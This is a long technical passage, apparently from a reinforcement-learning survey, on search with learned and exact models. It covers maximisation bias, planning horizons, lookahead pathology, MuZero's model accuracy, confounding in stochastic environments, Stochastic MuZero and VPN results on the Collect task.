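The worst case is still possible, since the 2026 paper also constructs a problem without randomness that comes arbitrarily close to the factor of two in the ordinary bound. With an accurate model, the loss from a short horizon also depends on the problem's rewards and transitions. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies several properties that limit this loss.

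### Breadth and the largest of many estimates

Suppose four actions are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the four averages 1.03. That average rises to 1.77 with 16 actions, and to about 3.2 with the 1,024 leaves of a full tree with four actions and five levels. This effect, called maximisation bias, appears whenever an algorithm takes a maximum over uncertain estimates, including in the Q-learning target.

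If the bias were the same for every action at the root, it would do no harm, because all the scores would rise together. The harm comes from unequal noise. In the following example, action A is truly worth 0.4 and its leaf estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5. Action B is worth 0 and its leaf estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the average of the largest estimate behind each action, without discounting:

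| Leaves behind each action | Action A (worth 0.4) | Action B (worth 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.28 | 1.77 |

With one leaf each, A correctly looks better on average. With four leaves each, B looks better, and with 16 its lead is larger. The value estimates are equally good in all three cases, so the extra leaves alone reverse the choice.

A trained agent is likely to have this kind of unequal noise. It mostly takes the actions it considers best, so its training data contain few examples of what follows other actions. A search also tries these rare actions, whose estimates are the noisiest.

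### Deeper search with an exact simulator

Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) tested this on Atari in *Improve Agents without Retraining*. Instead of a learned model, they used an emulator that runs on a graphics card, so every imagined state and reward was exact. The value estimates came from published Rainbow agents (Rainbow is DQN with several later improvements), which had trained on 50 million frames and received no further training. For each decision, the program expanded the full tree to a fixed depth and took the first action of the best path.

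In many games, the search lowered the score, in some cases to the level of random play. The drop was largest at depth one, where an action's score is still almost entirely a value estimate. In a typical mistake in *Breakout*, the ball was falling and the agent had to move left. The Q-values for the current screen favoured left, but after one simulated step, the state that followed "left" had the lowest Q-values. Those low values were accurate, because the state was familiar from training and the agent was close to losing the ball. The states that followed the other actions were rare in training and their values were too high, so the search moved the agent right.

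The one-step search and the original agent chose the same action in only 18 per cent of states in *Breakout* and 2 per cent in *Frostbite*. Hallak and colleagues also measured the Bellman error, the difference between a Q-value and the estimate one step later. The error was about 1.5 times as large in *Breakout*, and twice as large in *Frostbite*, for actions the agent would not have chosen as for those it would have.

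Their correction treats the estimates as normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_o$ behind the agent's own choice and a larger one, $\sigma_e$, behind every other action. For $A$ actions and depth $d$, the excess bias of the other actions is approximately

$$\sigma_e\left(\sqrt{2d\log A} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \sigma_o\left(\sqrt{2(d-1)\log A} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The maximum of $n$ noisy estimates grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log n}$, which explains the square roots. Here $n$ is about $A^d$ for the other actions and $A^{d-1}$ for the agent's own choice. The corrected search multiplies this excess by $\gamma^d$ and subtracts it from the score of every action except the agent's own choice. It estimates the two standard deviations from the Bellman errors at the root, so it needs no additional data. Hallak and colleagues also multiplied the correction by a tuned constant.

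With the correction, scores rose steadily as depth increased. At depth four they were often more than twice the original agent's, and in *Beam Rider* about five times. In *Asteroids*, search worked just as well without the correction. Uncorrected search did worst in *Frostbite*, which has the full set of 18 actions and therefore the largest bias.

Plain search also worked well when the agent used it during training. In this case the agent visits the states that the search leads to, so it learns their values. Hallak and colleagues trained DQN with search for two days on the same hardware at each depth:

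| Game | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asteroids* | 2,093 | 2,613 | 4,794 | 17,929 | 1,594 |
| *Breakout* | 385 | 581 | 420 | 620 | 327 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 1,644 | 2,923 | 3,498 | 4,021 | 3,600 |
| *Space Invaders* | 675 | 1,602 | 2,132 | 2,550 | 2,162 |
| *Video Pinball* | 229,129 | 244,052 | 442,347 | 345,742 | 641,235 |

Depth four gave the best result in four of the five games, although the scores in *Breakout* and *Video Pinball* did not rise with each increase in depth. The Rainbow column comes from published runs after a comparable amount of training. Rainbow could not use an emulator for planning, so the comparison favours the searching agents.

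*How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) showed that learning can fail to move towards the optimal values if the agent chooses actions with a multi-step search but bootstraps from the ordinary value estimate. The paper recommends bootstrapping from the value that the search has already computed for the state after the first action. Hallak and colleagues made this change an optional setting, and it helped in several games. VPN and MuZero also take their bootstrap values from a search.

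### Shorter horizons when data are scarce

Maximisation bias also affects the choice between whole policies. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied agents that estimate a model from a little data and then follow that model's optimal policy. They varied the planning discount, $\gamma$, but always evaluated the policies with the task's true discount, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. A discount of $\gamma$ corresponds to a horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so 0.99 means 100 steps and 0.6 means 2.5.

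A longer horizon allows more policies to look optimal. When $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts, so if the rewards are known and there are no ties, exactly one policy can be optimal whatever the transitions are. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, almost any policy can be optimal under some set of transitions. In a problem with 10 states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal. With so many candidates and little data, a policy may look best in the model because of sampling errors. A shorter horizon limits this overfitting, as a simpler model does in ordinary machine learning.

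Jiang and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}} - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $n$ is the number of samples for each state and action, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that can be optimal with discount $\gamma$. The first part is the cost of ignoring distant rewards and shrinks as $\gamma$ rises. The second is the cost of errors in the model and grows with $\gamma$, but more data reduce it. The best planning horizon therefore becomes longer as the data increase.

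One experiment used 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states and two actions, and learned models from 5 to 50 recorded sequences of ten steps each. The true discount was 0.99, but the best discount for planning averaged only 0.4 to 0.65, rising with the amount of data. Choosing the discount by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from the model, came close to the best choice for each amount of data.

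The effect also appeared in Monte Carlo tree search with an exact model. The experiments used *RockSample*, a task in which a robot decides which rocks to collect using an unreliable sensor, and ran 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations per decision. The best depth was always intermediate, and it increased with the number of simulations. The model is correct, but the search uses only a sample of the outcomes it could produce. With few simulations, a deep tree has too few samples at each state to give reliable averages.

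### Worse decisions from correct values

Searching more can also hurt when every value in the tree is correct. Researchers found this effect, which they called lookahead pathology, in the early 1980s in artificial two-player games, where deeper minimax search (which assumes that both sides play their best move) chose worse moves. Later work attributed it mainly to many moves per position, weak similarity between neighbouring positions, and value estimates with few distinct levels.

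Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, looked for the same effect in UCT, the classic form of MCTS. UCT adds an exploration bonus to each move's average value and has no policy prior. In their artificial games, each position is a win for one side. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win, and each other move loses it with a fixed probability, the critical rate. At a critical rate of 1, all of those other moves lose the win.

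The cause of the problem is easy to see with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1. The table shows the share of positions that are wins for the searching player at each level below its two possible moves:

| Further moves | After the winning move | After the losing move | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 |
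| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 68.8% | 65.6% | 3.1 |

The difference between the average values of the two moves halves with every level. If the search explores widely, most of its positions lie at the deepest levels, so the two averages become almost equal. UCT averages over all the positions it visits, including many that good play would never reach because they follow a bad move by either player. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that, at a critical rate of 1 and with a large enough exploration constant, more search makes UCT's decisions worse even when the values are perfect. The proof requires a very large constant, about 330 for 100 simulations, but the effect appeared at much lower settings in their experiments.

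They ran UCT with 10 to 100,000 simulations on 500 games for each combination of settings. At a critical rate of 1, adding simulations eventually made UCT less accurate than it was with 10, for every number of moves, exploration constant and type of value estimate they tried. At 0.9, this happened mostly with many moves and strong exploration, and at 0.5 it hardly ever happened. Minimax search also lost accuracy at critical rates of about 0.7 and above.

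Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep searches with the chess program Stockfish to estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of sampled chess positions have a critical rate above 0.9. However, this rate varies between chess positions and is constant in their games, and they did not show that UCT gets worse with more search in any real game. MuZero's search also concentrates on moves its policy prior rates as probable, so it spends fewer visits on obvious mistakes. Nguyen and Ramanujan did not test whether this prevents more search from making decisions worse.

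### How far MuZero's model supports search

A learned model adds another reason to stay close to familiar actions. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) compared MuZero's model with the true dynamics in three environments without randomness: the pole-balancing task *Cart Pole*, the spacecraft-landing task *Lunar Lander*, and *Breakout*. They trained 30 agents for each of the first two and 20 for *Breakout*, and saved the weights at several points. To measure the model's error, they compared the sum of discounted rewards it predicted for a sequence of actions with the real sum.

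Over a few steps, the model predicted the return of the agent's own policy almost perfectly. The error grew steadily with the horizon, even though the longest horizon, five or ten steps, did not exceed the unroll length used in training. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its data.

He and colleagues then tested every possible action sequence of eight steps in *Cart Pole* and four steps in the other two environments, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern held in all three environments and seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's choices became less varied.

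Search is supposed to find better policies than the current one, so saved models were also tested on policies that the same agent reached later in training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage of training. In *Cart Pole* and *Lunar Lander*, early models made large errors on later, better policies. Search with an early model could therefore miss a better policy because the model does not predict its high return. The effect was weaker in *Breakout*, where the five-step horizon may have been too short to reveal differences in reward.

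In the last experiment, the agents planned with either the learned model or the true dynamics, and with either the normal policy prior or a uniform one that gives every action the same probability. He et al. replaced the value network with simulated random play to isolate the model's contribution.

| Environment | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| *Cart Pole* | Works partly, far below the true dynamics | Better than the prior alone with enough simulations |
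| *Lunar Lander* | Fails completely | Better than the prior alone with enough simulations |
| *Breakout* | Fails completely | No better than the prior alone |

Even where planning with the normal prior helped, the gain was much smaller than with the true dynamics. This test demands more of the learned model than normal use does. The random play ran for up to 128 steps in *Lunar Lander*, but training had unrolled the model for only ten. A real MuZero agent would also have used its value network instead of random play. With the value network, planning clearly improved on the policy prior throughout training in all three environments. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model cannot support an unrestricted search, but weak evidence about how much the model contributes to MuZero in normal use.

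The prior seems to keep the search in the region where the model is accurate. In *Cart Pole*, simulated paths had smaller errors with the normal prior than with the uniform one, and the visit counts stayed closer to the prior. Grill and colleagues found that MuZero's search penalizes moving away from the prior, but this penalty weakens with more simulations, so a very long search is less protected against model errors.

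Planners for continuous control have needed similar restrictions. In the agent of Sikchi and colleagues, a separate policy network trains the value function while the planner chooses the real actions. The two can begin to favor different actions, which makes the value function unreliable for the states the planner visits. To address this, the agent samples action sequences near those of the policy network. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), which improves a later planner of this kind, also constrains the policy.

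He et al. limit their conclusions to models trained only on rewards, values and policies. They suggest that a latent loss, such as EfficientZero's, could help a model generalise to unfamiliar actions when data are scarce, but they did not test this.

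## Planning when the environment is random

VPN, TreeQN and MuZero predict one next abstract state for each action. In a game with dice, card draws or randomly placed pieces, that one state has to represent every state that could follow. Whether this works depends on what the model learns to predict and on how many steps the search looks ahead.

### The value of an average outcome

Suppose an agent tries to jump over a pit that stretches from position 1 to position 3. With equal probability, it lands at position 4, which has a value of 6, or the wind pushes it back to position 0, which has a value of 2. Without rewards or discounting, the jump has an expected value of 4.

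A deterministic model that learns to predict the next position by minimising squared error settles on position 2. The expected error there is 4, compared with 8 for either real outcome. Position 2 is in the pit, however, where the value is 0, so a search with this model would reject the jump in favour of an alternative worth 1. The value of the mean differs from the mean of the values:

$$V(\mathbb{E}[s']) = V(2) = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V(s')] = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 6 = 4$$

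The average value of the possible next states always equals the value of the average next state only if $V$ is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the numbers describing the state, plus a constant. For example, if the value were 2 plus the position everywhere and the average next position were 2, both would be 4.

A deterministic model that predicts images has a similar problem. Each predicted pixel is its average value over the possible next images, so the prediction would show two half-transparent agents, one on each side of the pit. The value network was never trained on such images, so its output for them is unreliable.

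A model trained directly on values avoids this. After the jump, its value target is 2 or 6 with equal probability, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is 4. The abstract state can be any vector that the value function maps to 4, even if it corresponds to no real position.

Oh and colleagues conjectured that a deterministic model of this kind is enough in a random environment, and they tested VPN on a version of Collect with random elements. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, proved the conjecture for one step. Their proof assumes that the states form a connected space, that the transition probabilities, encoder and value function are continuous, and that the encoder gives each state its own vector. The average value of the possible next states lies between their smallest and largest values,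 and a continuous function on a connected space takes every value in between, so some state has exactly that average value. The theorem shows that a suitable model exists, but training may still fail to find it.

A latent loss can bring back the averaging problem. With a squared distance, the imagined state that minimizes this loss is the mean of the encoder's possible outputs. Voelcker and colleagues point out that this is compatible with the value loss only if the value function is affine in the abstract state. An agent that needs the latent loss because its data are scarce may therefore learn less accurate values when the environment is random.

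### Past choices carry hidden information

Even a model trained on rewards and values can make errors when it imagines two steps ahead, because the agent that produced the training data chose its second action after seeing the result of the first. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a task called FuzzyBear. An agent enters a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. It sees which bear it is, then hugs it or runs away. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running gives 0. In a second version, the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6.

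The best policy in the forest is to hug the teddy and run from the grizzly. This earns $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$ on average, so the agent should stay at home.

Now suppose that a model predicts the reward from the starting state and the sequence of actions, as VPN and MuZero do. Its training data come from an agent that makes the sensible choice with probability $q$ for either bear. In these data, the share of hugs that involve a teddy is

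$$P(\text{teddy} \mid \text{forest, hug}) = \frac{0.5\,q}{0.5\,q + 0.5\,(1-q)} = q$$

The model then predicts a reward of $q \times 1 + (1-q) \times (-0.5)$ for "forest, hug". The correct prediction for an agent that commits to hugging before it sees the bear is 0.25, whatever the agent did in the past.

| Sensible choices in the data | What the agent really earned in the forest | Prediction for "forest, hug" |
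|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.313 | 0.625 |
| 90% | 0.425 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1 |

Once more than about 73 per cent of the choices are sensible, the prediction exceeds 0.6, and a search sends the agent into the forest. The model becomes more misleading as the agent improves. More data does not help, because the prediction already accurately summarizes what happened after past hugs.

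The type of bear affects both the action and the reward, but the model does not receive it as an input. Statisticians call such a variable a confounder. Rezende and colleagues give a medical example in which a model could learn that leaving hospital makes patients more likely to be healthy. Acting at random would remove the bias, but a random agent would need an enormous amount of data to reach the interesting states of a complex environment.

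### Plans that cannot react

Even after correcting for the confounder, a model predicts 0.25 for "forest, hug" and 0 for "forest, run", while an agent that looks at the bear first can earn 0.5. Both predictions are for open-loop plans, which fix the sequence of actions in advance. A closed-loop plan lets later actions depend on what the agent observes, as in Murphy's example of choosing up or down twice.

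In FuzzyBear, confounding makes the forest look better than it is, while open-loop planning makes it look worse. An open-loop search corrected for confounding happens to choose correctly when the reward for staying at home is 0.6. If the reward for staying were 0.4, the search would still stay at home, even though going into the forest and reacting to the bear would give an expected reward of 0.5.

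Rezende and colleagues address both faults by adding one variable to the model, the action the agent intended to take. The agent chooses an action based on what it sees, and then, with a small probability, a random action replaces it. The model learns to predict the intended action, and then to predict the reward from the intended action and the action actually taken. When the intended action is the same, whether the agent hugged or ran depends only on chance, so the model can compare the two actions fairly. This requires some random exploration, so that any action can follow any intended action.

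During the search, the model draws an intention at random, and the search then chooses the best action for it. With 90 per cent sensible intentions, and leaving out the random replacements, the calculation is as follows:

- Half of the draws are "hug". The bear is then a teddy 90 per cent of the time, so hugging is worth 0.85 and running 0.
- The other half are "run". The bear is a teddy only 10 per cent of the time, so hugging is worth −0.35 and running 0.

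The forest is worth $0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.425$, which is what the agent earned there, so the search selects staying at home. The agent's intention indicates which bear is likely to be there, although the model never predicts a bear. Each random draw also has only as many possible results as there are actions, even if the observations are detailed images.

In the experiments, search with learned models solved the version with the home option, except when the model lacked this correction. Search with the uncorrected model consistently led the agent into the forest. On MiniPacman, a small maze game with randomly moving ghosts, the uncorrected model also gave visibly lower rewards, both with a full search and with MCTS. With the corrected model, MCTS found a much better policy than the one that produced the training data.

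### Why MuZero still did fairly well

MuZero has no such correction, yet Rezende and colleagues found that it performed surprisingly well on random tasks. They examined its search trees on the bear task and traced its performance to several features of the search.

After a single action, MuZero's value estimate is correct because the agent had seen everything that influenced that action. The estimate for "forest" is therefore at most 0.5, which makes the search less likely to go there. The policy prior has the same effect, as long as the forest is not the most probable action.

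This protection weakens as the search gets longer. If the first visit to the forest returns 0.5 and the second follows "hug" and returns 1, the average is 0.75, which is more than the 0.6 for staying at home. After ten visits, nine of them through "hug", the average is 0.95. MuZero averages the estimates from all the nodes it visits, so the correct first estimate loses its influence only after many simulations. A MuZero agent that runs few simulations can therefore do well on a random task even if its model doesn't support planning there.

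The original Atari experiments hardly tested this weakness because they did not use sticky actions, a common setting in which the emulator has a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action instead of taking the one the agent chose. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes standard MuZero as strongest in deterministic or nearly deterministic environments.

### Stochastic MuZero

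Alternatively, the model can produce several outcomes and the search can branch on them. In *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a network to sort the possible effects of an action into a limited set of discrete codes, and searched over actions and codes. They tested the method on chess, treating the opponent as part of the environment so that its replies looked random. The method outperformed a version of MuZero trained on recorded games.

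Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2022), in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, built this idea into MuZero. Their agent, Stochastic MuZero, splits each transition into two parts. The first is the effect of the agent's action, which is deterministic and leads to an afterstate. In backgammon, the afterstate is the board after a player has moved but before the opponent rolls the dice. The second is the random event, which leads from the afterstate to the next state. The model keeps MuZero's representation function $h$ and prediction function $f$, and replaces the dynamics function with three others:

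$$as^k = \varphi(s^k, a^k), \qquad (\sigma^k, Q^k) = \psi(as^k), \qquad (s^{k+1}, r^{k+1}) = g(as^k, c^{k+1})$$

Here $as^k$ is the afterstate, $Q^k$ is its value, $\sigma^k$ is a probability distribution over the possible chance outcomes, and $c^{k+1}$ is the outcome that occurs.

The agent does not know in advance what the chance outcomes are, so it has to learn them. In *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022), which DeepMind released with the method, each of the five unrolled training steps works like this:

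1. Compute the afterstate from the current abstract state and the action that the agent really took.
2. Pass the next real observation to a separate encoder, which turns it into one of 32 codes.
3. Train $\sigma$ to predict this code, and train $Q$ towards the value target from before the action.
4. Feed the afterstate and the code into $g$, and train the reward, value and policy predictions for the resulting state as in MuZero.

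Gradients cannot flow through the choice of one of 32 codes, so training passes them back to the encoder as though its output had been used unchanged. An extra loss term keeps that output close to the chosen code. The network does not have to reconstruct the observation, so a code needs to record only what helps predict rewards, values and policies.

In the bear task, the two bears lead to different rewards and require different actions, so training encourages the encoder to give them different codes. The search can then choose to hug after one code and run after the other, which gives the forest a value of 0.5. If both bears shared a code, the confounding would return.

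The search tree alternates between decision nodes, where the agent acts, and chance nodes, where the environment responds at random. At a decision node, the program selects an action with pUCT, as in MuZero. At a chance node, it draws an outcome according to the predicted probabilities. The value of a chance node is the average value of the outcomes drawn there. The plan is closed-loop because each outcome leads to its own decision node with its own statistics.

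### Results in Go, 2048 and backgammon

Antonoglou and colleagues tested the agent on one deterministic game and two random ones. Schrittwieser (2022) reports in a blog post that the agent matched standard MuZero in Go. The learned outcome distribution collapsed to a single code there, so the additional functions did no harm when they were not needed. In backgammon, the model learned 21 outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice.

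In the puzzle game 2048, the player slides numbered tiles on a 4 by 4 grid to merge equal ones, and a new tile appears in a random empty cell after each move. Guei (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*, reports that Stochastic MuZero strongly outperformed MuZero and reached an average score of about 510,000. Synced (2022), in *DeepMind & UCL's Stochastic MuZero Achieves SOTA Results in Complex Stochastic Environments*, describes its performance across the experiments as similar to or better than that of AlphaZero, which plans without a learned model.

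Schrittwieser describes Stochastic MuZero as better than the best earlier specialised 2048 programs, all of which had the game's rules, while Guei calls the results comparable. Guei's own program, which used lookup tables for its values and an exact search several moves deep, averaged a score of 625,377. A program with perfect rules and a deep search can therefore still beat the learned model at 2048, although nobody has compared the two with equal computation.

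In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero beat GNUbg Grandmaster, a strong conventional program that searches every move and dice roll to a fixed depth. With about 20 legal moves per turn and 21 possible rolls, a sequence of three moves and the two rolls between them can lead to $20 \times 420^2$, or about 3.5 million, positions. DeepMind's pseudocode uses 1,600 simulations per move when training on backgammon, and Schrittwieser notes that the agent kept improving with more simulations.

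### What chance branching costs in depth

A search that considers every outcome becomes large very quickly. Guei counted the positions in a full search of 2048, averaged over 1,000 games:

| Moves ahead | Positions with random tiles | Action sequences alone, with four moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 139 | 16 |
| 3 | 4,384 | 64 |
| 4 | 139,966 | 256 |
| 5 | 4,419,504 | 1,024 |

Each additional move multiplies the number of positions by about 31, compared with at most 4 if the tiles were predictable. A budget of 140,000 positions is enough to look four moves ahead in the real game, but would be enough for more than eight without the random tiles.

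MCTS has to spread its simulations over the possible random outcomes, even though it does not visit all of them. If all 1,600 backgammon simulations followed a single move for each roll, each sequence of two rolls would receive 3.6 simulations on average. Stochastic MuZero adds one node per simulation, either an afterstate or a state, so it needs two simulations to extend a line of play by one move. With a budget of 50 simulations, its longest possible line is half as long as in standard MuZero.

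Guei compared full search with MCTS, using the exact rules and the same trained value function for both. A full search three moves deep, with about 4,400 positions, averaged 558,938 points. MCTS with 4,400 simulations averaged about 555,000, so concentrating on promising moves gained nothing with this many simulations. With 50,000 simulations, about eleven times as many, the best setting averaged 574,000, only a few per cent more.

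Larger searches during training did not always help either. Guei trained value tables for the game 2048 on targets from MCTS, then tested them with a search of 50 simulations. The average score was 224,000 for tables trained with one simulation, 265,000 with 50 and 176,000 with 800. When the test used 4,400 simulations, the tables trained with 800 did as well as those trained with 50. Guei suspects that the game's randomness is responsible but could not explain the effect.

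Smaller searches can be reasonable if the learning rule works with few simulations. Guei combined Stochastic MuZero with Gumbel MuZero, and the resulting agent averaged 394,645 points after training with only 3 simulations per move. That is about three quarters of the score Stochastic MuZero reached with 100. The two agents used different networks, so the difference in scores cannot be attributed to the number of simulations alone.

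Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle*, applied the AlphaZero version of this combination to a game in which the player fits blocks into an 8 by 8 grid. The player holds a few blocks, places one, and receives a random replacement. With three blocks in hand, the agent scored 6,544 points on average, close to the limit of 6,750. With two it scored 4,126, and with one only 39. Showing upcoming blocks raised the scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that the version with one block is too difficult, but they tested no other agent on it, so the score of 39 may partly reflect the limits of the search.

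### Many outcomes and continuous outcomes

Stochastic MuZero has 32 codes, enough to give each backgammon roll its own code. This is also enough for 2048, where a new tile has one of two values and appears in one of at most 15 empty cells. When an environment has more outcomes than codes, the encoder has to group outcomes, and a group can hide a difference that the agent reacted to in the past.

Rezende and colleagues discuss this risk for a similar method, which groups observations into clusters and uses the cluster number as the chance outcome. If a cluster leaves out part of the observation, it may not fully remove the confounding. If the observations contain many irrelevant details, the method may need an unrealistically large number of clusters. Their intended-action method avoids needing so many outcomes, because the number of outcomes depends only on the number of actions. However,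 the search gets information about the environment only through the earlier policy's choices. If that policy ignored an important difference, the intentions carry no information about it.

When outcomes are continuous, the model can predict the mean and variance of a normal distribution over the next abstract state and draw samples from it, instead of listing the outcomes. Voelcker and colleagues studied models that sample in this way and found that the usual value loss trains them incorrectly.

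### Value losses that favour too little randomness

Let $\hat s$ be a sample from a stochastic model and $s'$ the real next state, drawn independently. If the target in MuZero's value loss is simply $V(s')$, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(V(\hat s) - V(s'))^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}[V(\hat s)] - \mathbb{E}[V(s')]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[V(\hat s)] + \mathrm{Var}[V(s')]$$

The first term is the error that training should remove. The middle term penalises the model for being random, even if its randomness is correct. The last term does not depend on the model.

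In the pit example, the real outcomes have values of 2 and 6. A perfect stochastic model has no error in its mean, but its loss is 8, with 4 from its own variance and 4 from the environment's. If the model could instead always predict a state with a value of 3, its loss would be $(3-4)^2 = 1$ plus 4 from the environment's variance, a total of 5. Minimising the loss would therefore select the wrong model over the perfect one. Voelcker and colleagues call such a loss uncalibrated, because the model that minimises it may give the wrong average value.

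Because a learned model can be sampled as often as necessary, their correction draws several next states from it, averages their values, and subtracts an estimate of that average's variance from the loss. With two samples, the perfect model's own variance adds only 2 to the loss, and the correction removes it. The expected loss is then 4, lower than the wrong model's 5. Deterministic models have no variance to penalise, so their loss is calibrated even when the environment is random.

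Training the value function with the same loss, as MuZero does, causes a separate problem. With a perfect stochastic model, the imagined jump may end at position 0 while the real one ends at position 4. The loss then pushes the value of position 0 towards 6. Because the two outcomes are independent, the targets for both positions average 4, and the value function no longer distinguishes them. Subtracting the variance does not reliably restore the value of each state. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend the corrected loss for the model and ordinary bootstrapped targets for the value function.

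Stochastic MuZero should largely avoid this mismatch. During training, its dynamics function receives the code of the outcome that occurred, so the imagined state and its target belong to the same event. However, Voelcker and colleagues point out that passing gradients straight through the choice of code gives biased updates.

In tests on 1,000 small, randomly generated problems with a fixed policy, the correction did not help when transitions were almost deterministic. As the randomness increased, the corrected loss reliably gave the lowest value error. The MuZero-style loss did badly even in nearly deterministic problems, because the models started out very random and the value function learned from their samples.

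A larger experiment used normally distributed abstract states to control simulated dogs and humanoids in seven tasks. The correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks and made little difference on the dog tasks. Stochastic models outperformed deterministic ones on the dog tasks, but a deterministic model did best on the humanoid tasks. The simulator is deterministic, so the gain on the dog tasks cannot come from modelling real randomness. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that a stochastic model makes it harder for the value function to exploit the model's errors.

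## First comparisons with Q-learning: Collect, box pushing and nine Atari games

Unlike an ordinary Q-network, VPN and TreeQN simulate future steps and build each Q-value from a predicted reward and the value of the next abstract state. Either change could raise an agent's score on its own. Oh et al. (2017) and Farquhar et al. (2018) made the first comparisons with Q-learning, and some of their experiments separate the two effects.

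### The Collect task

In Collect, the agent has 20 steps to gather as many goals as it can. Each episode has a new random maze on a 10 by 10 grid with eight goals. Each goal adds 2 points and each step subtracts 0.2. In the code that Oh and colleagues published, each of the four options stops at a goal as well as at the next junction or the end of the corridor, and each square crossed uses one of the 20 steps.

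Going to the nearest goal first is a reasonable rule, but it can lead the agent away from a cluster of goals that it could have collected in the same time. The agent can collect six of the eight goals in 20,160 different orders, and the best one depends on the whole maze. In one published example, DQN collected five goals, while VPN found the best route and collected six.

In the random version, each goal moves one square with probability 0.3 at every step. An option also repeats with probability 0.3, which carries the agent past the junction where it would normally stop.

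Oh and colleagues compared VPN at depth five with five alternatives:

- a greedy rule that always goes to the nearest goal
- a shortest-path solver that tries every route and assumes that nothing random happens
- a DQN with about as many weights as VPN
- VPN with a planning depth of one
- an observation-prediction model that predicts the next grid, combined with a separate value network and a search to depth five

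The DQN was a fairly strong baseline. It had the same encoder, transition and value modules as VPN, but no outcome module, and it had outperformed the original DQN design in preliminary tests.

The table shows the average reward per episode. The agents trained only on standard mazes, and the other rows show how they performed with five goals instead of eight, or with more walls.

| Mazes | Greedy rule | Shortest path | DQN | VPN, depth 1 | Observation model, depth 5 | VPN, depth 5 |
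|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, standard | 8.61 | 9.71 | 8.66 | 8.94 | 9.30 | 9.29 |
| Deterministic, fewer goals | 5.13 | 5.82 | 4.57 | 4.92 | 5.45 | 5.43 |
| Deterministic, more walls | 7.79 | 8.98 | 7.08 | 7.64 | 8.36 | 8.31 |
| Random, standard | 7.58 | 7.64 | 7.85 | 7.84 | 7.55 | 8.11 |
| Random, fewer goals | 4.48 | 4.36 | 4.11 | 4.27 | 4.09 | 4.45 |
| Random, more walls | 7.04 | 7.22 | 6.72 | 7.15 | 6.79 | 7.46 |

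The differences look small because even the greedy rule does well. On the standard deterministic mazes, VPN's lead of 0.63 over DQN amounts to roughly one extra goal in every three episodes. The best route beats the greedy rule by 1.10 points. DQN gained 5 per cent of that difference, VPN at depth one 30 per cent, and VPN at depth five 62 per cent.

### Separating depth from architecture

VPN at depth one does almost the same computation as this DQN, which also transforms the abstract state for each option and then evaluates the result. The main difference is that VPN predicts the reward and discount separately and learns them from observed rewards and durations. Comparing DQN with depth-one VPN therefore measures the effect of the architecture, and comparing VPN at depths one and five measures the effect of depth.

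| Mazes | Gain from architecture | Gain from depth |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, standard | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Deterministic, fewer goals | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Deterministic, more walls | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Random, standard | −0.01 | 0.27 |
| Random, fewer goals | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Random, more walls | 0.43 | 0.31 |

Depth contributed more than architecture in five of the six settings. The architecture helped most in mazes with more walls. This is likely because the reward for stepping onto a goal is the same in every maze, so a module that predicts only the reward still works when the layout changes. DQN has to combine that reward and all later rewards into one number.

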